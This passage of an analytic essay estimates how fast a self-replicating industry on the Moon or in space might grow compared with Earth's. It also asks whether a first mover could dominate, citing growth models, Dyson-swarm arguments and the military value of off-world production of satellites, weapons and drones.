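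Binder then lets production methods change, but only to techniques that some factory has already used. Firms would stop building offices, bring average plants closer to the best ones, and make cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment when the stock doubles every year. Once labour is cheap, they would also revive older methods that use more workers and less machinery per tonne, as an American steel mill did in 1947 compared with one in 2017. His central estimate with these changes is a doubling time of four to eight months. For a purpose-built solar power system, with thin plastic panels that last one year, he estimates a doubling time of ten days to a month. That figure covers only the power system and the factories that supply it. Robots, vehicles and chips need longer supply chains, and he says they may slow growth more.

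Binder doubts that chips would slow growth much, because they are a small part of the machinery an economy needs, but he has not studied them in detail. His tables use industry averages and let more investment expand any industry, so they might not show a shortage of one special machine. About a year is therefore a safer estimate than four months for the first years of fast growth.

### Growth that speeds up

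The doubling time stays constant if technology does, but Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how it might shrink over three stages. First, AI directs human workers, watching them through cameras and advising each one. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold, as a one-time gain, because workers would become twice as productive, firms would run three times better, and people who had lost office jobs to AI would double the manual workforce. Robots then replace the workers, and factories begin to build more factories. In the last stage, very small machines assemble things on an atomic scale.

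They estimate a doubling time of about a year at the start of the robot stage. First, American factories produce about half the value of their own buildings and machines each year, which suggests doubling in two years, and AI management and night shifts could shorten that. They also compare the price of a robot, about $100,000, with the $240,000 of work it might do in a year. The robot would pay for itself in five months, but doubling that fast would mean building new factories in weeks, so they lengthen the estimate to a year or two and then allow for cheaper engineering. Their appendix gives a looser final estimate of a few years per doubling. For comparison, the world's stock of robots took six years to double most recently.

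Growth then speeds up because manufacturers learn. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled between one and five times, and if robots cost half as much to make, the stock of robots grows twice as fast. Suppose costs halve every three doublings, the figure for the economy as a whole, and the first three doublings take a year each. The next three take six months each, the three after that take three months each, and the total never reaches six years however many doublings follow. Something has to stop this acceleration. Davidson and Hadshar suggest a minimum doubling time of days or weeks, because fruit flies can double in number in days and rats in about six weeks. But flies and rats eat food that other living things have already made, so they are weak evidence about machines that must make lathes from rock. Forethought labels the note as rough and has limited confidence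 in its conclusions.

### Why many economists expect less

Most economists expect much slower growth, largely because production is a chain of tasks and the ones that are hardest to speed up hold back the rest. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks weak links. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so in their model even an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer. In Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the large gains are far off because growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. There is some historical support for this view, since automation accounts for around half of past growth but has not made growth explosive, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a seminar with both economists.

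Forecasts vary widely. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites Jones and Tonetti's estimates that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, enough to double an economy in under six years. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in a reply titled *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly from expecting automation sooner.

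Binder replies that weak links matter less than they seem to, because workers whom machines replace can move to the tasks that remain. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. He also measures steel, power and machines, not GDP. Childcare and live music may stay expensive without slowing a machine factory. Moving displaced workers is a good answer for the Earth, but it works badly on the Moon, where there are none. People could steer robots there by radio, but any job that needs human hands has to wait until the owner sends a person.

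Much of the quarrel is about whether and when full automation will arrive. On what would follow it, Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find wide agreement among economic models. Today, machines without workers to run them produce little, so extra machines soon stop paying. In the simplest model of full automation, output is

Y = AK + BL

where K is the stock of machines, L the number of workers, B what each worker produces, and A (not the A in Binder's equation) how many new machines one machine can build in a year. If A is constant, output grows exponentially with no new inventions. If A rises, growth is superexponential. The robots might double in one year and triple in the next.

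The usual objection to such fast growth is that land and minerals are fixed. Trammell and Korinek answer that natural resources earn less than 5% of income, and that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the ground. But a fixed resource still limits growth in their own model. If the resource earns 5% of income and technology improves by 1% a year, full automation raises long-run growth from about 1.5% to 20% a year. That is a very large increase, but output would still take three or four years to double, not one. Space could loosen this limit, since an owner there can use more sunlight and rock as its industry grows.

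Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, also finds that basic growth models predict acceleration once machines do all the work, partly because a larger economy produces more inventions. It warns that the models may leave out other bottlenecks that shape today's growth. In a note on Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, Vasco Grilo similarly objects that Binder has shown only that an industrial explosion is possible and has said very little about how likely it is.

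### What changes off the Earth

All of these estimates come from economies on Earth, which have air, water, carbon and thousands of suppliers. Moving the factory to space would speed growth up in some ways and slow it down in others.

The clearest gain from moving industry to space is more sunlight. A panel in open space gets about 1,360 watts per square metre without interruption, roughly seven times the day-and-night average at a sunny site on Earth, and needs no batteries. (Most of the Moon's surface is dark half the time.) Power is the slowest industry in Binder's solar economy, so the gain could be large. But even with completely free energy, his model economy would take about five and a half months to double using today's methods, compared with 17 months otherwise, so better sunlight could at most triple the growth rate.

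A factory in space also has no neighbours to object to it and no population to feed. Binder estimates that an economy on Earth that reinvests half its output would double every 20 months. A factory in space could reinvest all of its output, which would speed up growth by another factor of two.

The losses are harder to quantify. Binder's growth rate applies to a complete economy in which every industry already exists at a workable size, and a 100-tonne seed lacks most of them. Low closure also limits growth to what shipments from Earth can support. If launches can deliver 10,000 tonnes of parts a year and the factory makes 96% of its own mass, it can add at most 250,000 tonnes a year, however fast its machines could copy themselves. Radiators for waste heat add further mass. NASA's 1980 design would need some 4,000 square metres of radiator, which would weigh 20 tonnes at an assumed 5 kg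 per square metre, so each copy would take about a fifth more material.

Distance matters most when growth is fast. If every new machine spends a time L in transit before it starts work, the growth rate falls from r to the value of g that satisfies

g = r × e^(−gL)

If new machines spend a year in transit, which is typical for a trip between the Earth and an asteroid, a doubling time of one year increases to about 19 months, and a doubling time of one month increases to five. An industry that spreads from asteroid to asteroid therefore cannot double every month if most of its new machines have to travel. An industry that stays on the Moon could avoid nearly all of this delay.

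Designers of lunar factories have assumed that a factory would take six months to two years to copy itself, which is about the range that Binder estimates for the Earth. Nobody has tested either range, so the agreement proves little, but it makes equal doubling times a fair starting point for a comparison.

### Twenty-three doublings behind

Suppose the world has 10^9 tonnes of industrial machinery, a round assumption to set the scale. A 100-tonne seed is ten million times smaller, so it starts about 23 doublings behind. If both stocks double in the same time, the ratio never changes. After five doublings, the seed is 3,200 tonnes and the machinery on Earth is 32 billion tonnes. The seed can catch up only if it doubles faster or if growth on Earth slows.

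Growth on Earth would eventually slow, and waste heat sets one limit. People use about 2 × 10^13 watts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Spread over the Earth's surface of 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, this heat averages 0.04 watts per square metre, too little to matter for the global climate. A hundred times as much heat would be about 4 watts per square metre, similar to the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which would raise temperatures by around 3 °C in the long run.

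A ruthless owner could exceed this ceiling by accepting more warming. Solar panels on dark ground or on the sea also add little heat, because the surface would have absorbed the light anyway, although panels on bright desert can add as much heat as the electricity they deliver. But the possible increase is small compared with the gap. Binder's figures imply that panels on all of the Earth's land would supply about 300 times today's energy use, less than two doublings above the ceiling.

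If machinery grows in proportion to energy use, the Earth's stock will stop growing at 10^11 tonnes, between six and seven doublings from now. A 100-tonne seed needs about 30 doublings to reach the same mass, and a million-tonne seed about 17. The years in the table are counted from the day the seed starts work, and they hold as long as the Earth has reached its ceiling by the time the two stocks are equal.

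| Seed | Doublings to draw level | Doubling time of one year | Six months | One month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tonnes | 30 | 30 years | 15 years | 2.5 years |
| 1 million tonnes | 17 | 17 years | 8.5 years | 1.4 years |

The date depends mostly on the doubling time in space. If growth sped up as in Davidson and Hadshar's arithmetic, with the growth rate doubling after every three doublings in size and no doubling taking less than a month, the 100-tonne seed would need about seven years instead of 30. A larger seed also helps, but landing a million tonnes on the Moon would take about 38,000 launches of a rocket that lifts 100 tonnes. An economy that had already grown a hundredfold could afford this more easily, as the million tonnes would be only 0.001% of its machinery. Building up industry on Earth first may therefore be the quickest route to a large industry in space.

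To overtake the Earth before the Earth reaches the ceiling, the seed would have to complete 30 doublings while the Earth completes fewer than seven, so it would have to grow about four and a half times as fast. On the figures above, free energy and full reinvestment could together make it grow six times as fast. That would be enough only if the lunar factory matched factories on Earth in every other respect, and designs that lack bearings, lubricants and chips are far from doing so. Claim 2 is more believable if space overtakes the Earth late, after growth on the ground has reached its limits.

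An owner who wants only to outproduce its rivals' arms factories needs fewer doublings. If the rest of the world puts 1% of its machinery into weapons, an industry in space could match that output after about 23 doublings, instead of the 30 or so needed to match all of that machinery. To do so, it would have to stop growing and make only weapons.

Sunlight would also limit industry on the Moon. NASA's design uses 17 kilowatts per tonne of machinery, close to the 20 that the assumption above implies for the Earth, so a lunar industry that matched the Earth's 10^11 tonnes would use 1.7 × 10^15 watts. Solar panels of 20% efficiency covering the entire Moon would supply only about 2.6 × 10^15 watts. That industry could therefore not double in size without collecting sunlight in space.

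### The whole output of the Sun

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, of which the Earth intercepts about 2 × 10^17, or one part in two billion. Collecting the Sun's entire output would supply nearly 200 billion times as much power as the Earth's heat ceiling allows. Growing from that ceiling to the Sun's full output would take about 37 doublings. A 100-tonne seed that doubled every year could in principle reach full output in under 70 years, including the time needed to reach the ceiling.

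*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how machines could take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of mirrors and solar collectors around the Sun, as part of an argument about why we see no aliens. The process starts from one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. The paper assumes that the collectors turn a third of the sunlight into power and beam it back, that a tenth of that power is used to launch material into space, and that half the material is usable. Each batch takes five years to become working collectors.

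Armstrong explained in a talk that power does not grow for the first five years, then jumps when the first generation of collectors switches on. By the paper's figures, a square metre of collector takes about three days to collect as much energy as was spent on its material. Power therefore grows several hundredfold over a five-year cycle, an average of one doubling about every six months. The planet is gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years.

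Only energy and the five-year delay limit growth in this calculation. It sets no separate limit on the supply of excavators, furnaces and mass drivers, although machinery limits growth in Binder's economy even when energy is free. It also assumes a large seed, whose panels would deliver about 1,800 times as much power as NASA's lunar factory needs.

Heat is also a problem near the end. The Quantum Milkman's blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that if the Sun's whole output went into the planet as heat, its surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. If the surface has to stay below about 2,000 kelvin, where rock melts, and lifting wastes as much energy as it uses, removing the whole planet takes about 850 years. Lighter collectors would shorten this greatly. Armstrong and Sandberg allow nearly 4 kg per square metre. If a hundredth of that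 were enough, the owner would need only about 1% of Mercury and could lift it in some 14 years at the same temperature. At 1,000 kelvin, which is easier on machinery, lifting that 1% would take over 200 years.

This heat does not matter in the early years. On Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, the power reaches about 6.5 × 10^15 watts after roughly a decade. That is three times the Earth's ceiling, but it would add only about 4% to the heat Mercury gets from the Sun.

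## Whether a head start in space would last

Even if it doubled in size every year, an industry in space would need decades to collect a large part of the Sun's output, and rivals could use that time to build their own. Claim 3 is that they would not catch up. Whether that is true depends mostly on the doubling time and on whether the first to arrive can keep rivals away from anything they need.

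### What a delay costs a follower

Suppose two owners land identical seeds of N0 tonnes, each stock doubles in a time T, and the second seed starts work a time L after the first. At time t the leader has N0 × 2^(t/T) tonnes and the follower has N0 × 2^((t − L)/T). Dividing one by the other gives

leader's stock ÷ follower's stock = 2^(L/T)

The ratio does not depend on the time t, so it stays the same as long as both owners keep growing at this rate, although the gap in tonnes keeps widening. The follower can cancel its delay by landing a seed that is larger than the leader's by the same factor. In the table, the delay is one year and the leader's seed is 100 tonnes. The last column is for the case where both owners grow until they have used up a shared resource, such as the sunlit ground on the Moon, without fighting over it.

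| Doubling time | Leader's advantage | Seed the follower needs to draw level at once | Leader's share when the pool runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 times | 200 tonnes | 67% |
| 6 months | 4 times | 400 tonnes | 80% |
| 3 months | 16 times | 1,600 tonnes | 94% |
| 1 month | 4,096 times | about 410,000 tonnes | 99.98% |

At yearly doubling, the follower has to land an extra 100 tonnes, which takes about four launches of a rocket that lifts 100 tonnes. At monthly doubling, it needs about 16,000 launches. The Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. A lead that long in space would put the leader ahead by a factor of 16 at yearly doubling, but at monthly doubling the leader would have filled the Moon before the follower landed.

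These figures assume equal growth, and a small difference in doubling time can outweigh a head start within a few years. If the follower's stock doubles in a shorter time T′, it draws level at

t = L × T/(T − T′)

If the leader's stock of machines doubles every 12 months, a follower that starts a year later but doubles its stock every 10 months catches up six years after the leader's landing, when both stocks have doubled six times. The follower might well be faster, since it can see which of the leader's machines wore out and can land newer ones. But the leader would have more practice building machines. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

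Limits on growth can close the gap or preserve it. If each owner has a separate limit of the same size, the leader stops growing on reaching it, the follower reaches its own a time L later, and the ratio falls to 1. If they draw on a common pool, the follower can't use what the leader has already taken, so the leader keeps its larger share. The Earth's capacity to absorb waste heat is a common limit, but nobody can reserve part of it, because a follower can keep adding heat after the leader has stopped.

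### Economies that grow faster as they get bigger

Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world, by Tom Davidson, gives a reason why a lead might widen. In recent history, countries have doubled their output about every 30 years. Once a country can turn output into more labour, in the form of AI and robots, its growth rate could rise with the size of its economy, and output would follow

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

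where Y0 is the starting output and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. A country with a larger Y0 reaches the steep part of the curve earlier. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe only part of the path.

Suppose one country is 50% richer than another and both grow at 3% a year. The poorer country is then 14 years behind. If both later speed up until their output doubles every two years, and the poorer country is still 14 years behind, the leader will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as rich. This follows from the delay formula when the doubling time T shrinks and the lag L doesn't change. Similarly, an owner with a one-year lead in space would have twice its rival's stock while stocks double every year, and 4,096 times as much if both sped up to doubling every month.

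Trade makes it harder for a leader to outgrow the rest of the world. Countries that trade with one another grow roughly as one economy, so the United States, with about 25% of world output, would fall behind if the other 75% traded together. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The essay calls this plausible because Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900, and a similar eightfold rise in America's output relative to everyone else's would give it about 72%. But Britain took four centuries, so its rise is weak evidence that a country could do the same within a few years. The essay's other route, a bloc, is more plausible because the United States and its main allies already produce about half of world output.

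A bloc that shut out everyone else might later split. If 51 of 100 equal parties can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can outgrow the remaining 25, so cautious parties might refuse to join at all. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

He finds it harder to answer the objection that technology spreads. The leader has to invent things, while followers can copy them, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the 20th century. A follower could buy a robot and take it apart to learn how it works. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are also outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn a great deal by directing them. Many of the first robots that build robots would therefore come out of factories in countries such as Germany.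 He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to keep technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely happen through a coalition that extends today's export controls on AI chips.

A follower might copy the leader's machines too slowly to catch up. If AI makes the leader's engineers a hundred times faster, a machine that a follower's unaided engineers need a year to take apart and reproduce will be obsolete before they finish. A follower whose AI is nearly as good avoids this problem because it can copy faster too. A lead in AI may therefore matter more than a lead in factories.

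An industry on the Moon would probably leak less technology than one on Earth, because its owner would not have to sell the machines and no foreign customer or worker would get near them. But its AI systems and robots would be similar to those that companies sell on Earth, and as long as the factory imports chips, it depends on suppliers who can also sell to rivals trying to catch up. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which are used to make chips.

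The essay's example is a company, which would leak less than a country. To overtake everyone else, it has to double its $1 trillion of capital every month for nine months. If it took longer, its rivals would have equally good AI and more machinery, so they would gain more experience with each doubling and probably improve their machines faster. The company could start with a doubling time of about 2.4 months and still reach $512 trillion in time if its growth rate rose smoothly and doubled with every eightfold increase in capital. By the end, it would have to double its capital every nine days.

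A much smaller advantage might be enough for military purposes. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, suggests that twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology. This matches the historical pace of one doubling every 30 years, and it makes sense if the richer country is further along the same path. But a lunar industry that is twice as large because it started a year earlier is only about one year ahead in technology.

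### Taking what nobody owns

The essay's other argument is about resources instead of growth rates. It has five premises, some of them implicit:

1. Nearly all the energy in the solar system is unclaimed.
2. Technology will make that energy usable, which could raise output by a factor of about a billion if raw materials do not run short.
3. A country with a temporary lead in technology, wealth or arms can take these resources before others do.
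4. It can hold on to what it takes.
5. Once technology reaches its limits, output depends on resources, so a country's share of resources sets its share of output.

If each country takes space resources in proportion to its economy, the leader can make an existing lead permanent. Suppose a country produces 90% of world output because its technology is ahead. Without claims in space, its share would eventually fall as it ran out of things to invent and the others copied what it had. But if it first takes 90% of the solar system's resources, the others will still have only 10% of the energy even after copying all its technology.

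Expanding into space would create new dominance only if it were winner-takes-all, so that a country with 60% of world output ended up with over 90% of the resources. If the country took only 60% of them, it would gain nothing on its rivals. Forethought's essay describes a winner-takes-all outcome as plausible but leaves the question open. Rivals who foresaw this outcome would have strong reason to resist. The leader might try to reassure them by committing to respect their sovereignty, but such a promise would be hard to enforce against a country a thousand times stronger.

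With a one-year head start and identical seeds, the leader ends up with over 99% of a common pool only if its industry doubles in less than about eight weeks. That pace is hard to sustain across the solar system, because a year in transit for each new machine stretches a one-month doubling time to about five months, which cuts the leader's share to about 84%. The delays in the table suggest that speed alone could produce a winner on the Moon, where travel takes hours or days, but that elsewhere the winner would need a longer lead or some way to keep others out.

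### Three stages, and a follower's bill

Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, makes a case that the first mover would win. He describes three stages in which someone could take lasting control: of the Earth, through AI or self-replicating machines; of the solar system, through a Dyson swarm (a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun); and of the galaxy. His rough guess is that the outcome is about 70% settled in the first stage and 30% in the second, with almost nothing left for the third. He thinks someone could start building a swarm between 2035 and 2060 and finish it in 20 to 60 years, using material from asteroids.

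In Stone's model, the first mover's collectors power the mining of material for more collectors. Their total area grows about 80-fold in four years and about 150-fold in five. To catch up, a follower would have to multiply the leader's initial investment by the same factor. If the leader spent $500 million, a follower starting four years later would need $40 billion.

An 80-fold increase in four years means a doubling about every seven and a half months, similar to the optimistic estimates for industry on Earth. The dollar figures are only illustrative, and the starting sum looks far too small. NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission cost about $1 billion and brought back 122 grams of asteroid material. At the stated prices, though, catching up would be affordable, since the United States spends more than $40 billion on its armed forces every month. Stone's better point is that building and launching that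 many collectors might take years, while the leader keeps growing.

Stone also claims that 0.1% of a full swarm would generate 700 million times more energy than the Earth, but the arithmetic does not support this number. A thousandth of the Sun's output is 3.8 × 10^23 watts, about 2 million times the sunlight the Earth receives, or about 19 billion times the power people use. Either ratio is large enough for his argument. His related claim, that an owner with 0.1% of a swarm is at least 80% of the way to a complete one, is right if progress is measured in doublings. Growing from the 1.7 MW of NASA's lunar factory to the Sun's full output takes about 68 doublings, and only ten come after the 0.1% mark.

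Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who posts as kokotajlod, agreed with Stone that a one-year gap would be decisive, but he expects no such gap between powers that have the technology. He argued that machines that can copy themselves in space could also do so on Earth, so everyone who had them would start immediately. He compared waiting a year to the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century. His argument is strong if several powers get the technology together and growth is very fast, as in his example of a doubling every month. If growth only doubled output each year, a year's delay would leave a country behind by only a factor of 2, and a government might accept that to avoid the expense of going first. The argument also does not cover powers that have the machines but cannot launch them. Stone answered that a country far behind on Earth could put its effort into space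 while the leader was busy at home.

Growth on Earth might decide which country dominates before space becomes important. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum (*All of Tom_Davidson's Comments + Replies*), Davidson asked Stone whether settling the solar system gives the first mover any advantage beyond that of ordinary superexponential growth. He guessed that Earth has room for so many orders of magnitude of growth that one country could gain a decisive advantage without leaving it. Stone granted that the two threats are similar. He suggested that the first mover in space might shut others out, reach resources first and defend them, or benefit from its early start once growth on Earth slowed. But he was open to the possibility that expansion into space hardly matters.

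The Earth's heat limit allows the world's energy use to grow only about a hundredfold, which counts against Davidson's guess, at least for the quantity of machinery. If two powers each used half of the total at the start, one could end up using at most about 200 times as much energy as the other, and only if the other did not grow at all. Better technology could still raise output per watt, and even a tenfold advantage in arms production might decide a war on Earth.

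Another commenter doubted that anyone could build a swarm discreetly, because existing technology is too far from what it would require. Small, poorly funded groups are working on separate pieces, and the commenter compared them to a medieval blacksmith next to a modern battery factory. A programme larger than Apollo might close the gap sooner, but everyone would notice it. The size of the gap is unclear. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out that forecasters have hardly considered how difficult a Dyson swarm is to develop, though they have thought hard about how capable AI might become. It could name only one public attempt that makes explicit assumptions about AI, Binder's design for a fast-growing solar power system. If the work takes decades even with excellent AI, rivals have time to notice and begin their own, so the objection also weakens the case for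 a long lead, even one that isn't secret.

### What could shut latecomers out

The best sites on the Moon are the few patches of high ground near the poles, where Metzger and colleagues assume a factory could run 70% of the time, instead of 40% elsewhere. If growth is proportional to running time, a rival's factory elsewhere would take 21 months to double in size if a polar factory took a year. After ten years the polar factory would be about 20 times larger, even if both had started on the same day, and the ratio would keep rising.

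This advantage would last only until the good ground was full. A square kilometre has room for fewer than 90 factories the size of NASA's. A single factory would fill that area after six to seven doublings, and the leader would then have to expand onto the same poor ground as everyone else. Nuclear reactors or power from satellites would also make the site matter less. Asteroids are much harder to monopolise. The main belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10^18 tonnes, so an industry that had already reached 10^11 tonnes would need another 24 doublings to use it up.

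Owners of solar collectors could exclude rivals in a different way, by placing their collectors closer to the Sun, where they shade those farther out. Stone expects a race inwards that ends where the collectors overheat. A shell at a tenth of the Earth's distance from the Sun has a hundredth of the area of one at the Earth's distance, so its owner could intercept all the sunlight with about a hundredth of the material. But a flat black sheet facing the Sun settles at about 58 °C at the Earth's distance and about 770 °C at a tenth of it, which is far too hot for ordinary solar cells. Inner collectors also orbit faster than outer ones, so they cannot stay in front of a particular rival's collectors. Instead, they dim the light for everyone farther out, but only slightly until they cover a large part of the Sun.

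Shading could leave a single winner, but not necessarily the one who started first. A latecomer with collectors that tolerate more heat could build closer to the sun, inside the leader's swarm, and block its sunlight with far less material. The leader would see this coming and probably attack, so the outcome depends on whether resources in space are easier to hold than to take.

Occupying a place does not by itself keep others out. David T, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point about Earth orbits. A large number of satellites makes both newcomers and incumbents dodge more often, but newcomers can still enter. The satellites also wear out, so the occupier has to keep paying to replace them. Shooting down newcomers would exclude them, but he regards that as an act of war that would bring only a temporary advantage. He makes an exception for Dyson swarms and other giant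 solar arrays, where he thinks the outcome is unpredictable.

Stone thinks defence has a large advantage between stars. He estimates that a defender could hold off an attack with a fifth of the attacker's effort, and perhaps as little as a twentieth. An attacker 100 light years away sees its target as it was a century ago and has to wait another century to learn whether a strike worked, while the defender can rebuild from material close at hand. Inside the solar system, light delays are only minutes or hours, so most of this advantage disappears. Stone expects fights between spacecraft to favour the attacker before anyone has built much.

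Hiding might protect the weaker side. Aviel Parrack once took comfort in the thought that a group could scatter small powered sites through interstellar space, where even a very aggressive rival would not bother to search for them all. If that works, it protects latecomers as well as leaders, because a leader could not be sure it had found every small factory, and one it missed could grow. But a group that survives by staying small and dark collects little sunlight, so hiding does little to stop someone else from collecting most of it.

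If defence is easier than attack, the leader keeps what it has taken, but followers can settle and hold whatever is left. The result is closer to proportional shares than to a single winner. If attack is easier, a large leader could destroy a follower's first factories, but its own holdings would also be vulnerable, because collectors and factories follow predictable paths and a rival on Earth could draw on the whole planet's industry to attack them. One owner could take nearly everything by force only if it were large enough both to crush newcomers and to withstand their counterattacks. A 100-tonne seed that doubles every year is still only 3,200 tonnes after five years, so the leader would first have to survive a long period when it was easy to destroy.

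## From factory output to weapons that reach their targets

Suppose the owner survives the years when its factories are easy to destroy and ends up with a large industry off the Earth. Claim 4 is that this industry could make weapons that reach their targets. The owner would have to use it to build a stock of weapons, and those weapons would have to arrive in time and be able to hit something that matters.

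Stockpiling weapons slows the industry's growth. An industry that doubles every year, like NASA's 1980 design, makes roughly its own mass in goods each year. Making a million tonnes of weapons a year therefore takes about a million tonnes of machinery, which a 100-tonne seed would reach after about 13 years. If the industry then makes only weapons for a year, it will be half as large from then on as it would otherwise have been. A leader that did this would lose a one-year head start in machinery.

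A stock of weapons in orbit is difficult to use because satellites keep moving, so most are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. *Space Weapons Earth Wars* (Preston, Johnson and colleagues, 2002), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, measures this with the absentee ratio, the number of weapons in orbit for each one within reach of a target when needed. The study puts the ratio at three to six for attacks on the ground and at several dozen for shooting down missiles just after launch. An owner with 6,000 bombs in orbit could therefore use only 1,000 to 2,000 promptly against any one region.

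Delivery also takes a lot of fuel. RAND estimates that launching a weapon into orbit and bringing it down on a target takes about 50 times the weapon's weight in fuel, compared with about 40 times for a weapon that aircraft carry to a distant war. Government Executive's *Report questions cost effectiveness of space weapons* (2007) says that a later report, *Arming the Heavens*, found that a constellation of space weapons would be enormously expensive and of questionable effectiveness. Both studies considered weapons launched from the Earth. Making weapons on the Moon would remove most of the launch cost, so it would be easier to afford weapons that are out of position most of the time.

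### Control of orbit

Off-world production helps most in orbit, because orbit is so hard to reach from the ground. All the world's rockets put only a few thousand tonnes into orbit a year. An off-world industry that made a million tonnes a year could send out a million one-tonne spacecraft each year, compared with a total of well over 10,000 working satellites today. To match that from the ground, a rival would have to launch a rocket that lifts 100 tonnes 27 times a day.

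Large numbers are useful because an interceptor in orbit can't reach every satellite. Turning a low orbit by 30 degrees takes a delta-v of almost 4 km/s, which is more than it takes to leave the Moon. An interceptor therefore mainly threatens satellites in nearly the same orbital plane. In *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), a panel discussion at CSIS, a Washington think tank, Clayton Swope says a shared plane is more worrying than a close approach, since most satellites have no reason to share another's plane. To threaten everything in low orbit, an owner would need interceptors in many planes.

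It would also need fuel. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which tracks the anti-satellite capabilities of 13 countries, told the same panel that two Chinese satellites appeared to have refuelled in high orbit several times in 2025. One manoeuvre used about as much fuel as a satellite normally burns in six years. Satellites that cannot refuel have to ration such moves. A lunar industry could supply oxygen, which makes up most of the mass of chemical propellant, so its owner's satellites could dodge, pursue and escort much more freely than those of a rival that has to launch all its propellant from Earth.

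This advantage is weakest in low orbit, where rivals on the ground are close. A missile needs only about 3 km/s to climb to 500 km, because it doesn't have to stay there. A satellite at that height moves at 7.6 km/s and passes overhead at predictable times. Preston and colleagues compare weapons in orbit to stone forts, because neither can gather where the fighting is, so an attacker can concentrate on the few within reach. The United States, Russia, China and India have all destroyed satellites in weapons tests, and the debris from every satellite destroyed in low orbit endangers the owner's other satellites too.

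An attack from the ground takes hours to reach the high orbits used for communications and days to reach the Moon, so an owner with far more spacecraft than anyone else would have time to respond and could probably keep control there. To be safe in low orbit, the owner would also have to destroy missile launchers on the ground, some of which are mobile and hard to find.

### Drones for a war on the ground

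A drone made on the Moon needs a way to reach the Earth and survive entry into the atmosphere. Suppose each drone weighs 10 kg and needs another 30 kg of carrier, propellant and heat shield. A million tonnes of yearly output then gives

1,000,000,000 kg ÷ 40 kg = 25 million drones a year

The 30 kg is a fairly tight assumption. A rocket going from the Moon to the Earth needs a delta-v of about 2.7 km/s. At an exhaust speed of 4.5 km/s, propellant would make up 18 of the 40 kg, leaving 12 of the 30 kg for the engine, tanks and heat shield.

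Current drone production on Earth gives a sense of scale. The Ukrainian figures in the table come from Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026), UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026), and TechRadar's *More than any other country in the world*. *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial*, from TechRadar's French edition, also gives an estimate for Russia. FPV drones are small attack drones that a pilot steers through a video link.

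| Producer | Drones a year | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 10 million, with a target of 20 million | President Zelensky, July 2026 |
| Ukraine, FPV drones only | 8 to 9 million planned for 2026 | Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament |
| Ukraine | about 4 million in 2025, 5 to 6 million in 2026 | independent analysts |
| Russia | 1.2 to 1.8 million | Ukrainian intelligence |
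| China | about 2 million, mostly civilian | a commonly quoted estimate |
| The lunar industry | 25 million | the calculation above |

The Ukrainian figures cannot all measure the same thing. TechRadar's *L’Ukraine veut produire jusqu’à 20 millions de drones* describes the 10 million as capacity, which might explain part of the gap between the president's figure and the analysts'. Ukrainian officials also say that reaching 20 million depends on money from allies, so some capacity may be idle for lack of buyers. The Chinese figure is a poor guide to what China could build in a war, because Chinese factories supply many of the motors, batteries and other parts for small drones made elsewhere.

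Even on the president's figure, the lunar industry would make two and a half times as many drones as Ukraine. But factories on Earth could beat it with a small share of their output. Drones made on Earth need no spacecraft, so a million tonnes would yield 100 million 10 kg drones, four times as many as the Moon could deliver from the same mass. The world's carmakers already make more than 100 million tonnes of vehicles a year, so a million tonnes is less than 1% of their output.

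Delivery also takes less fuel on Earth. A lorry that carries 20 tonnes of drones for 1,000 km burns about 300 kg of diesel, or 15 grams for each kilogram of cargo. The lunar route takes 1.8 kg of propellant for each kilogram of drone. That compares better with RAND's figure for weapons that aircraft carry to a distant war, so the lunar route might suit an owner with no bases near the fighting. Carriers from space could also release drones deep inside a country without crossing its borders, although long-range missiles from Earth could do the same.

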